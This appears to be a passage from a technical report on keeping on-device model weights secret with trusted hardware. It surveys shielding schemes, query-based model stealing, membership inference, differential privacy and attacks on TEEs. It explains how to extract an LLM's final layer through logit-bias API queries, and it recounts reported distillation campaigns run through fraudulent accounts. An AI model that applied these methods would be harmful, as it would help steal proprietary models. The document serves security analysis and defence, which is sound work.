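Collapse relies on every exposed column coming from a single private column. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a defence that mixes columns in pairs. For example, the GPU could receive *u* + 3*v* and 2*u* + 7*v* in place of the private columns *u* and *v*. Neither mixed column points in the same direction as *u* or *v*. If the GPU's two results are *y* and *z*, the TEE recovers the output for *u* as 7*y* − 3*z* and the output for *v* as *z* − 2*y*. Recovery takes a few operations per pair, regardless of column length.

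The defence mixes the rows in a similar way, so the TEE must mix the inputs to match. It also keeps the sparse and low-rank masks. In a prototype, one BERT block took 903 milliseconds to process a 768-token input, about the same as the 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak.

Zhou and colleagues then ran Collapse against the new defence in nine of the ten cases. MNLI has three possible answers, while SST-2 and QNLI have two.

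| Model | Task | Query-only surrogate | Surrogate after Collapse | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | CIFAR-100 | 68.44% | 53.40% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base | MNLI | 45.80% | 35.86% | 0.78 |
| BERT-Base | SST-2 | 58.20% | 59.97% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | MNLI | 66.41% | 66.99% | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | QNLI | 62.11% | 70.75% | 1.14 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | SST-2 | 51.17% | 66.94% | 1.31 |
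| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | 72.36% | 74.74% | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | QNLI | 67.58% | 67.48% | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SST-2 | 69.53% | 63.96% | 0.92 |

The average relative accuracy of 1.00 does not show perfect black-box level security, because it combines a gain of almost 16 percentage points for the attacker on the smaller Qwen model with a loss of 15 points on the image classifier. The attacker's failure on one firm's image classifier does not protect another firm that ships the Qwen model.

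The losses should not count in the defence's favour anyway. If the disguised weights make the surrogate worse, the attacker can discard them and train the public base model on the same labels. The attacker can usually tell which surrogate is better by testing both on a few labels set aside from training. Replacing every ratio below 1 with 1 for this reason raises the average to 1.06.

It is uncertain whether the highest ratio reflects a real leak. The query-only surrogate scored 51.17% on SST-2, barely better than guessing, but that result comes from a single training run. The larger Qwen model reached 69.53% on the same task with query-only access. A second run might have brought the smaller model close to 67% as well, in which case the disguised weights would have contributed nothing. The published average cannot settle the question for this case, but repeating both attacks many times would.

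A more serious limitation is that Zhou and colleagues did not adapt Collapse to the new defence. They designed the mixing to defeat Collapse, so the attack's failure was expected. An attacker who knew about the mixing might look for pairs of base columns that together explain an exposed column. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 such pairs, although the row mixing and the masks would make the search harder. Nobody has reported trying this search. Zhou and colleagues leave adapted attacks to future work and explicitly do not claim general security.

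TransLinkGuard shows that an average ratio near 1 can mean little without such a test. In the paper's own experiments, the average of 1.01 included a ratio of 1.36 for GPT-2 on MNLI, where the surrogate reached 47.81% and query-only access 35.17%, and a ratio of 0.79 for another model on the same task. The paper tested one attack adapted to the scheme, in which the attacker retrained the part of each layer that depends on the TEE, and it gained little. The paper did not test matching the shuffled weights to the public model, which later brought surrogates within about half a percentage point of white-box access on average.

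## Measurements of what queries alone reveal

Nearly every test of partial shielding compares an attack on the device with one that only sends queries. Even a perfect black-box level guarantee would leave the device's owner able to do whatever a query-only attacker can, so the protection it gives depends on what an attacker can do with the model's answers alone.

The accuracy of surrogates built from queries alone varies widely, even on a single task. On CIFAR-100, it was 15% in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 44% in the ArrowMatch tests and 68% in the Collapse tests. In all three, the attacker had at most about 1% as many labelled examples as the firm. The benchmark used ResNet18 and the other tests used ViT-Base, a stronger network, which explains part of the gap. But the two ViT-Base results differ by 24 percentage points, so details such as the training method evidently matter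 too.

### Training a surrogate from answers

Attackers have been able to copy simple models exactly for at least a decade. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) describes attacks on the commercial services BigML and Amazon, including one that works by solving equations. Suppose the skin app had a single unit that computed a weighted sum *z* of the pixels and reported its confidence in eczema as 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A confidence of 0.81 means *z* is ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.45, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. With 784 pixels, 785 suitable photographs are enough to find all the weights, as with a purely linear layer.

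Large networks have too many layers for this method. Knockoff Nets (2019) is designed only to imitate the model's behaviour. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes how the attacker submits pictures from a public collection such as ImageNet, records the full list of confidence scores for each, and then trains a public pre-trained network to produce the same lists. The pictures do not have to relate to the model's task. A skin classifier given a photograph of a bicycle might return 0.5 for eczema and 0.3 for psoriasis. These scores are meaningless as a diagnosis, but they show how the network reacts to certain shapes and colours.

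The attacker does not need to know the model's architecture, its training data, or even what its classes mean, but a good base model is important. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) reports that Knockoff Nets worked well even when the surrogate had a different architecture, as long as both networks started from pre-trained models. The method is still a standard test, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of two attacks.

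*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while methods that generate artificial pictures need millions. The choice of pictures can matter as much as the number. In the ShadowNet designers' tests, an attack using pictures from the right collection did far better with fewer queries than one using a different collection, though the two attacks also differed in method.

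The owner of a device can easily make that many queries. At the speed that Zhang and colleagues measured for a fully shielded ResNet18, an owner could collect 50,000 answers in under two hours and a million in a day and a half, without paying anyone. Only a counter inside the TEE would limit the owner to the fewer than 500 queries that the benchmark allows.

### Labels and confidence scores

A label that names one of 100 classes conveys at most 6.6 bits of information, so 500 labels convey at most about 415 bytes, far too little to specify millions of weights. A surrogate trained on so few labels gets nearly all its ability from the public base model, which is why the choice of base model has such a large effect.

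Scores give an attacker more information per answer than labels alone. If the app returns 0.81 for eczema and 0.12 for psoriasis, the attacker learns that the photograph has some features the network associates with psoriasis, and can train the surrogate to give similar scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that attackers who receive only labels can still train a copy, though less effectively.

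Hiding the scores often slows an attack without stopping it. In the single-unit example, the label "eczema" shows only that *z* is positive. But the attacker can blend two photographs that get different labels and search for the mixture at which the label changes. Each query halves the remaining range, so 20 queries locate the change to within about a millionth of the original range. At that point *z* is zero, which gives the attacker an equation again. Finding 784 such points takes about 16,000 queries, compared with 785 when the scores are visible, and yields a copy that gives practically the same labels as the original.

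### Recovering a layer of a production language model

Some language model interfaces return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used these probabilities to recover the whole final layer of two OpenAI models.

A language model turns a prompt into a list of *h* internal numbers. Its final layer, a matrix *W*, converts these into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In the original LLaMA models, for example, the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens and *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192.

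Suppose a model has two internal numbers, *u* and *v*, and scores four possible tokens as *u*, *v*, *u* + *v* and 2*u* − *v*. A prompt that gives *u* = 3 and *v* = 1 produces the scores 3, 1, 4 and 5. A second prompt that gives *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 produces 1, 2, 3 and 0. A third that gives *u* = 4 and *v* = 3 produces 4, 3, 7 and 5, the sum of the first two lists. Every other list will also be a weighted sum of those two, so an attacker who sees only the scores can tell that the model has two internal numbers.

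In general, the scores for *n* prompts form a matrix

*Q* = *WH*

where each column of *H* contains the internal numbers for one prompt. The rank of *Q*, which is the number of independent lists of scores, cannot be larger than *h*. It reaches *h* once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts. Rounding errors blur the count in practice, so Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, much as ArrowRevelio's designers did to count mask directions. On six open models, they were off by at most one in five cases. For the smallest GPT-2 model they found 757 instead of 768, and on inspection the model turned out to use only 757 dimensions.

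The same calculation gives the final layer, *W*, multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix *G*. Queries can't reveal *W* exactly, because a model with *WG* as its final layer and internal numbers adjusted to match would give the same answers.

No production interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Suppose the most likely token is "the", and the attacker adds 10 to the score of "cat". If "cat" now comes out 7 ahead of "the", it was 3 behind before. Each query can compare four tokens with "the", so the attacker can work through the whole vocabulary.

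| OpenAI model | Internal numbers | Cost of finding that number | Cost of the full layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiment, confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers deleted the extracted weights afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

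The attack would still have worked if the interface had hidden the probabilities. An attacker who sees only the chosen token can raise another token's bias until the model picks that one instead, and the bias needed reveals the difference between the two tokens' scores. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the interface returned probabilities. Removing the bias option would stop both versions, but developers use it for legitimate purposes such as restricting a model's output to certain words.

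In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the stolen layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond that layer, because the layers before it are not linear. Earlier researchers had recovered every weight of small ReLU networks, but their methods do not scale to production language models.

However, if a firm privately trains only the last layer of a public model, that layer is its only secret. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2021 attack on such models by Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. If the skin app used the public ResNet18 unchanged up to its last layer, which has 512 inputs, the attacker could compute those inputs for any photograph. With exact scores, 513 suitable photographs would give enough equations to reproduce the private layer's behaviour. Queries could therefore reveal almost everything the firm wanted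 to protect, even if a TEE hid the layer perfectly.

### Imitation of commercial models

The large-scale copying that AI companies have since reported uses distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, and does not recover any weights. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, and Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that they can also use the larger model's internal probabilities and activations when they do. An outsider generally has only what the interface returns, so hiding a model's internals limits the imitator.

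Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). The prompts concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally summarises for users.

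Later reports gave higher numbers. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic, in a letter of June 10, attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice.

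These counts come from the companies that say they are the victims. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 US think tank report, describes them as allegations that nobody has independently verified. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice. Some US developers also use distillation. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI models to some extent, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

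How much the imitators gained is also disputed. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development. Parts of their account are inconsistent. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

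Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought it unlikely that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers had kept up. She leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Distillation, she said, can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Someone who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities at once and can modify it freely. The White House's science adviser also said the imitators could not replicate the full capabilities of US models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

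The US agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but as SCSP points out, similar benchmark scores do not show what caused the progress. On SCSP's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. Earlier, the gap between the best US and Chinese models on the index was about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 that November.

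Even so, the disclosures show that well-funded competitors consider it worthwhile to send millions of queries for answers alone. They also show that it matters a great deal whether a provider can monitor its own service. Anthropic identified the campaigns from repeated prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts, none of which a firm can observe when its model runs offline on a customer's phone.

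### What one label reveals about training data

The simplest membership inference attack uses a single query and guesses that a photograph was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) mention this strategy in *White-box vs Black-box* as a special case of more elaborate ones.

An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the model labelled a picture correctly would have done well against the models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The ResNet18 in their membership tests correctly labelled at least 99.9% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures, but only 61.7% of new ones. The attacker would therefore have correctly identified at least 99.9% of the members and 38.3% of the non-members, or about 69% on average, compared with 50% for the benchmark's query-only attacker.

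With the complete model, the benchmark's attacker was right 82.8% of the time. The relative accuracy for an unshielded model is therefore 1.66 when measured against the 50% expected from guessing, but 1.20 when measured against the 69% achievable from one label per picture. More than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing was available from those labels, without any access to the weights. The attacker must also know the correct answer for each picture, which for the skin app means having the acquaintance's diagnosis as well as the photograph.

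### What the weights add

Sablayrolles and colleagues claimed more generally that an attacker who knows the model's loss on a record gains nothing from the weights. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence given to the correct label. A confidence of 0.81 gives a loss of 0.21, and lower confidence gives a higher loss.

Their argument assumes that training is partly random and produces the weights *θ* with a probability proportional to

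exp(−[*ℓ*(*θ*, *z*₁) + … + *ℓ*(*θ*, *z*ₙ)] / *T*)

where *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the training records, *ℓ* is the loss on one record and *T* controls how random the training is. Weights that fit the training records well are therefore more likely. The attacker compares how likely the observed weights are with and without the photograph in question among the records. The losses on all the other records appear in both cases and cancel out. What remains is the photograph's own loss, and a threshold that depends on the losses of similar models trained without it.

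Suppose *T* = 1, the app gives the correct label a confidence of 0.81, and models trained without the photograph give it 0.30 on average. The odds that the photograph was in the training data then rise by a factor of 0.81/0.30 = 2.7. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability is now 73%. The calculation depends on the app's weights only through its confidence in the correct label.

This result covers an interface that returns scores, because the attacker has to know the loss. An app that returns only labels hides the loss, so moving from label-only to white-box access can still help the attacker even if the theorem applies. This is consistent with the DarkneTZ finding that hiding the last layer and the scores provided most of the protection against the attack tested.

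Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) showed in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that the assumption about training does not hold for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, because it takes sizeable steps and stops after a limited number of them. Under a more realistic description of this method, the likelihood of the weights also depends on how steeply the loss changes around them. The best possible attack needs the weights to calculate both how far the photograph would have pulled them during training and whether the other records pulled in the same direction.

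They built such an attack, IHA, and compared it with LiRA, the leading score-based method. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, to estimate the scores expected in each case. The table gives each attack's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing). It also gives the share of members each attack identified when it wrongly labeled 1% of non-members as members.

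| Dataset | AUC, LiRA (scores) | AUC, IHA (weights) | Members found, LiRA | Members found, IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.644 | 0.703 | 4.70% | 13.69% |
| MNIST-Odd (handwritten digits) | 0.568 | 0.542 | 2.77% | 2.61% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.578 | 0.594 | 2.98% | 4.06% |

The weights helped considerably on the shopping records and hardly at all on the pictures. IHA also has an unfair advantage because it requires knowledge of every other record in the training data, and it does much worse without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues therefore recommend it to auditors rather than present it as a practical attack. To check whether the extra knowledge explained the result, they gave the same knowledge to two score-based attacks on a smaller set of shopping records. Those attacks reached AUCs of 0.737 and 0.633, compared with 0.791 for IHA.

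*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still takes the older view that attacks without the weights are nearly as effective as attacks with them. This may be right for practical attackers, but it does not hold as a theorem about ordinary training.

None of this shows how much a language model's weights would reveal beyond what queries do. Suri and colleagues used networks with at most a few layers. The exact version of IHA needs a table with an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 110 million weights would need about 12 quadrillion entries. An approximation avoids the table and worked almost as well on the small networks, but it takes substantial time per record. The designers and attackers of disguised language models mostly measured how much accuracy an attacker could steal.

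Hiding the weights does more against copying than against membership inference. In the stealing tests by Zhang and colleagues, reading a ResNet18's weights raised the surrogate's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 15% to 82%. Their membership tests used a different, less accurate ResNet18. Reading its weights would have raised the accuracy of an attacker who had only one label per picture from about 69% to 83%. An attacker who already had the model's scores would probably have gained less.

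### Whether query-only access is a useful standard

The case for the black-box standard is that hardware can hide only what is inside it. No TEE can stop an app's answers to users from revealing information about the model, and a firm that offers its model online has accepted the same leak. Comparing a shielding scheme with query-only access separates leakage through the hardware from leakage through the interface. This is fair to the scheme's designers, who would otherwise be blamed for leaks that even full shielding would not prevent.

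The argument against the term "black-box level security" is that it can make a model sound more secure than it is. With that level of security, a thief could still have reached 95.8% accuracy on the ShadowNet designers' CIFAR-10 model, compared with the original's 98.1%. If a classifier is overfitted, a correct label reveals much of what the weights would. The term also suggests the access an online service gives, but the operator of an online service can also watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts.

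Both points are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A firm choosing between two shielding schemes can rely on relative accuracy, provided the query-only attack is strong. Absolute figures are needed when a firm is deciding whether to put a model on customers' phones at all. The firm needs to know how good a surrogate the best known query-only attack produces with the number of answers a phone's owner could realistically collect, and how often an attacker could identify a patient's photograph from the app's output.

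### Limiting the number of queries

A limit on queries can make copying more expensive, but attackers can spread their queries across accounts or devices. The 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported averaged under 700 exchanges each, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. If a skin app allowed 500 answers per phone, someone who wanted 25,000 would need 50 phones. A limit also doesn't cover answers that other people have already received. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that buying third parties' conversations is harder to stop than direct querying.

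Some providers go further and make the answers less useful for training. Google says its defences can degrade the performance of models trained on Gemini's answers, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says this advice deserves more scrutiny. Toner warns that measures against distillation are likely to affect legitimate users too. In a medical app, an altered answer could give a wrongly suspected user a misdiagnosis.

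Query limits do not prevent the simplest form of membership inference, because it needs only one query per photograph and any app that a patient can use must allow at least one.

### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a defense against membership inference that is applied during training. A training method is *ε*-differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of producing any particular set of weights by at most a factor of *e*^*ε*. Developers usually achieve a version of this by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise.

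Sablayrolles and colleagues derived a bound on what an attacker can then learn:

probability that the record was in the training data ≤ *λ* + *ε*/4

where *λ* is the probability before the attack. If *λ* is 50%, an *ε* of 0.01 keeps the attacker's estimate at or below 50.25%, and an *ε* of 1 keeps it at or below 75%. At 2 the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing.

The bound holds even if the attacker has all the weights and knows every other training record, as IHA requires. It also covers anything computed from the weights, including labels, scores and stolen copies. A firm that trained its skin classifier with a small *ε* would therefore not need a TEE to keep membership private, and the guarantee would still hold if someone broke the TEE.

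The guarantee usually makes the model less accurate, and a smaller *ε* reduces accuracy further. It also applies to each record separately. If a clinic supplied ten photographs of the same patient and *ε* was 0.1 for each, the value for the patient would be 1. Sablayrolles and colleagues propose a weaker condition for attackers who do not know the other records. It requires, with high probability, that the model's loss on a training record be only slightly lower than the average loss on that record among models trained without it, which limits memorisation.

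Differential privacy does not prevent model stealing. A classifier trained with it still works, so a competitor who reads the weights can sell the model. A firm that worries about both copying and its patients' privacy would need to hide the weights and train with differential privacy.

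## Attacks on the trusted hardware

The studies of partial shielding assume that the attacker can read everything outside the TEE and nothing inside it. An attacker who can also read the TEE's memory can get TEESlice's slices, ArrowCloak's secret numbers or a fully shielded model's weights, so the choice of design then hardly matters. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the TEEs in Intel's and AMD's server processors.

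### Side channels

A side channel is an effect of a computation that an outsider can measure, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses, and exploiting one doesn't require decrypting anything. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used only software on the host computer to trace the memory use of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. From these traces they reconstructed what users had typed to language models. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or word fragment in a table, and an attacker can work out the words from which parts of the table it reads. The tokenizer runs on the main processor, so a graphics card with its own TEE does not prevent the attack. The method worked on all three generations of Intel server processor that the researchers tried.

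This leak harms a cloud customer more than it harms the skin-app firm, because the phone's owner already knows what the photograph shows. The firm needs to hide its weights. An ordinary network reads all its weights in the same order whatever their values, so a list of memory addresses reveals the sizes of the layers but little about the weights. Encryption keys may be more exposed. In a standard test, Hornetz and colleagues recovered the secret key from a version of AES encryption that uses table lookups. A firm that used such a version to decrypt its model file inside the TEE could expose the key to the whole file.

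Other side channels leak the data itself. In *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, privileged software recovers data that a protected virtual machine left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

Intel's threat model for TDX excludes the kind of side channels that Hornetz and colleagues used. *TDXRay*, AMD's response to their paper, likewise describes the techniques as known and outside the scope of SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines. AMD leaves the defence to software developers, who can write programs whose timing and memory use do not depend on secrets. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer this way for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and found the slowdown acceptable, since running the model still took most of the time.

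### Attacks on encrypted memory

A server's memory chips are separate from its processor, so the TEE has to encrypt the data it stores in them. Current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, which means the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone watching the connection between the processor and memory cannot read a value directly but can see when it recurs, and can sometimes identify it by comparing it with known examples.

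The older version of SGX for PCs did not have this weakness, because its encryption changed with every write, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against physical attacks. But it supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). Intel gave up some of the older version's guarantees to reach a terabyte, which made it possible to fit large models in a TEE.

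Four recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module:

| Attack | Type of memory | TEEs affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Keys that sign attestation reports |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program in an AMD-protected virtual machine |
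| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Contents of a virtual machine protected by TDX, and forged attestation reports |

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its third-generation Xeon processors as the target of the two DDR4 attacks. It lists the fourth, fifth and sixth generations, which use the newer DDR5 memory, as the target of TEE.fail, so moving to newer servers did not solve the problem.

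The equipment for these attacks has become cheap. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues observed only the memory addresses that a protected program used, because the processor sent those unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, and they built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000. The Battering RAM team described a $50 device, according to The Hacker News (2025), and De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues list $159 of parts in *DDRop* (2026). These prices leave out the researchers' time, but the DDRop team has published its designs and firmware, so others need not repeat its research.

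DDRop exploits the lack of freshness, a guarantee that the processor reads the latest version of its data from memory. If an update never reaches the memory chip, the processor later decrypts the old contents and treats them as current. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to put another customer's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its memory in readable form. They then restored the original data, so the victim's attestation looked normal. TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents this result, but they could forge an attestation report in both modes.

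AMD and Intel do not regard physical attacks as faults they must fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues, and has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in processors already sold. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop to both companies before publishing it.

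Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one that interferes with how an AMD processor sets up SEV-SNP. A malicious hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

### Forged attestation

A firm can ship its model encrypted and release the decryption key only to a TEE that proves what it is running. In OPAQUE's system, as Pogorelec describes it, the customer's machine asks the firm's key server for a one-time challenge, and its hardware signs a report that combines the challenge with a fingerprint of the running program. The server checks the signature, the fingerprint and whether the hardware's key has been revoked. If all three checks pass, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can use it.

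The procedure depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted such a key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was up to date. They could then sign reports for programs running on any computer, even one without a TEE. An attacker who did this to the skin-app firm would receive the model's key in ordinary memory and could decrypt every weight. Pogorelec points out that a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has already extracted the key. Revocation helps only after someone discovers the theft.

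Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a graphics card in a different computer, while their own program ran without protection. On AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which the processor derives its attestation keys.

An attacker who reads one server's memory gets the models on that server. Forged attestation does wider damage, because an attacker with one extracted key may trick many firms into sending their models to an unprotected machine.

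### Relayed attestation

An attacker may also misuse a genuine report. Many systems send attestation evidence while setting up a connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The party checking the evidence must be sure that it comes from the machine at the other end. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that this assurance can fail. In a relay attack, the client accepts evidence from a genuine TEE but ends up with an encrypted connection to a different machine.

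The researchers examined seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and proved all of them insecure using ProVerif, a tool that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. A related paper, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), describes diversion attacks, which send a client to the wrong server. Sardar's group started the later analysis from a version they had already fixed against diversion, and the relay attacks remained possible.

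The relay attack works only if the attacker has the temporary private key that the genuine TEE created for the connection. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the public record of the flaw in Cocos AI, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and says that no complete workaround exists. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might be able to guess the key instead of stealing it if the TEE generated it from poor random numbers. They cite a fault that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return values that were not random enough while reporting success, though this does not show that anyone could guess a particular product's keys.

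For the skin-app firm, the client would be its key server, and a relay would send the model's key to a machine the attacker can read. The attacker would first need a small leak from a genuine TEE, such as one temporary key, and could then use it to steal the whole model.

Unlike deterministic memory encryption, this flaw is in software and protocols that developers can replace. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is complete. Privasys, one affected developer, made this change in September 2026, while the researchers considered Meta's system and Edgeless Systems' Contrast still vulnerable. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts the finding but argues that the flaw affects one way of connecting attestation to a network session and does not break the hardware. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but his distinction is consistent with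 the researchers' advice.

Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in the field, and compare its severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks. WireTap and TEE.fail have no score in that comparison, probably because the hardware makers chose to exclude physical attacks. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which problem is worse for a firm whose customer is the attacker.

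### When the attacker owns the device

The interposer attacks require control of the system's software and a chance to open the machine. In a cloud data centre, few people have both. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker could be an insider or bribe one, tamper with parts before delivery, or compel access through the law. Guards and locked racks make all of this harder, so the hardware makers can reasonably leave physical security to the data centre's operator.

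The skin app's attacker owns the phone, so physical access is the normal case. They can take the phone apart, keep it for months and replace it if they break it. The usual remedies do not apply. Chuang and colleagues report that since TEE.fail, some services have begun to check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular processors known to be in one. A customer's phone would always fail such a check. The firm also ships the same weights to everyone, so the attacker can choose the phone with the weakest protection and needs to succeed only once.

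However, none of the attacks on encrypted memory targeted a phone. De Meulemeester and colleagues say people need not worry about DDRop on everyday phones and laptops. Phone memory is usually soldered in place, which makes it harder to insert a board. But their reassurance is about people's own data, on devices that do not run the affected server TEEs, and does not show that a phone's TEE can keep a secret from the phone's owner.

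Models installed in a customer's building, such as Claude on machines that Amazon operates there, are an intermediate case because the customer controls the room. Protection then depends partly on locks, inspections and contracts, which a provider can enforce more easily against a hospital or a bank than against an anonymous app user.

### Putting the accelerator inside the TEE

If the TEE can include the accelerator, the whole model can run at nearly full speed with no weights exposed or disguised.

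*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) runs the model in a protected virtual machine on an Arm chip with a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator for neural networks. This avoids TrustZone's limits on memory and accelerators. A small trusted hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct control of the NPU and prevents the phone's operating system from reading the machine's memory. A hardware filter restricts which memory the NPU can reach. The chip maker's existing driver runs unchanged inside the virtual machine, whose image is about 17 MB.

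The main delay occurs when the NPU reaches an operation it does not support, which interrupts the program and briefly takes control out of the TEE. ASGARD divides the network to reduce these exits. In its best result, for the object-detection model SSD-MobileNetV1, exits fell from 13 to 2, and the protected version ran 1.36% faster than the unprotected one. Moon and colleagues describe the overhead in general as negligible, far below what ShadowNet reports on a different board.

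The slides for *ASGARD* name "malicious device owners" as the threat, but the paper excludes attackers who physically tamper with the hardware. *ASGARD* builds on Google's pKVM, a hypervisor that protects only against hostile software. It therefore stops an owner who has taken over the phone's operating system, which covers many realistic thieves. It also requires changes to the hypervisor, so the skin-app firm would depend on phone makers to install it.

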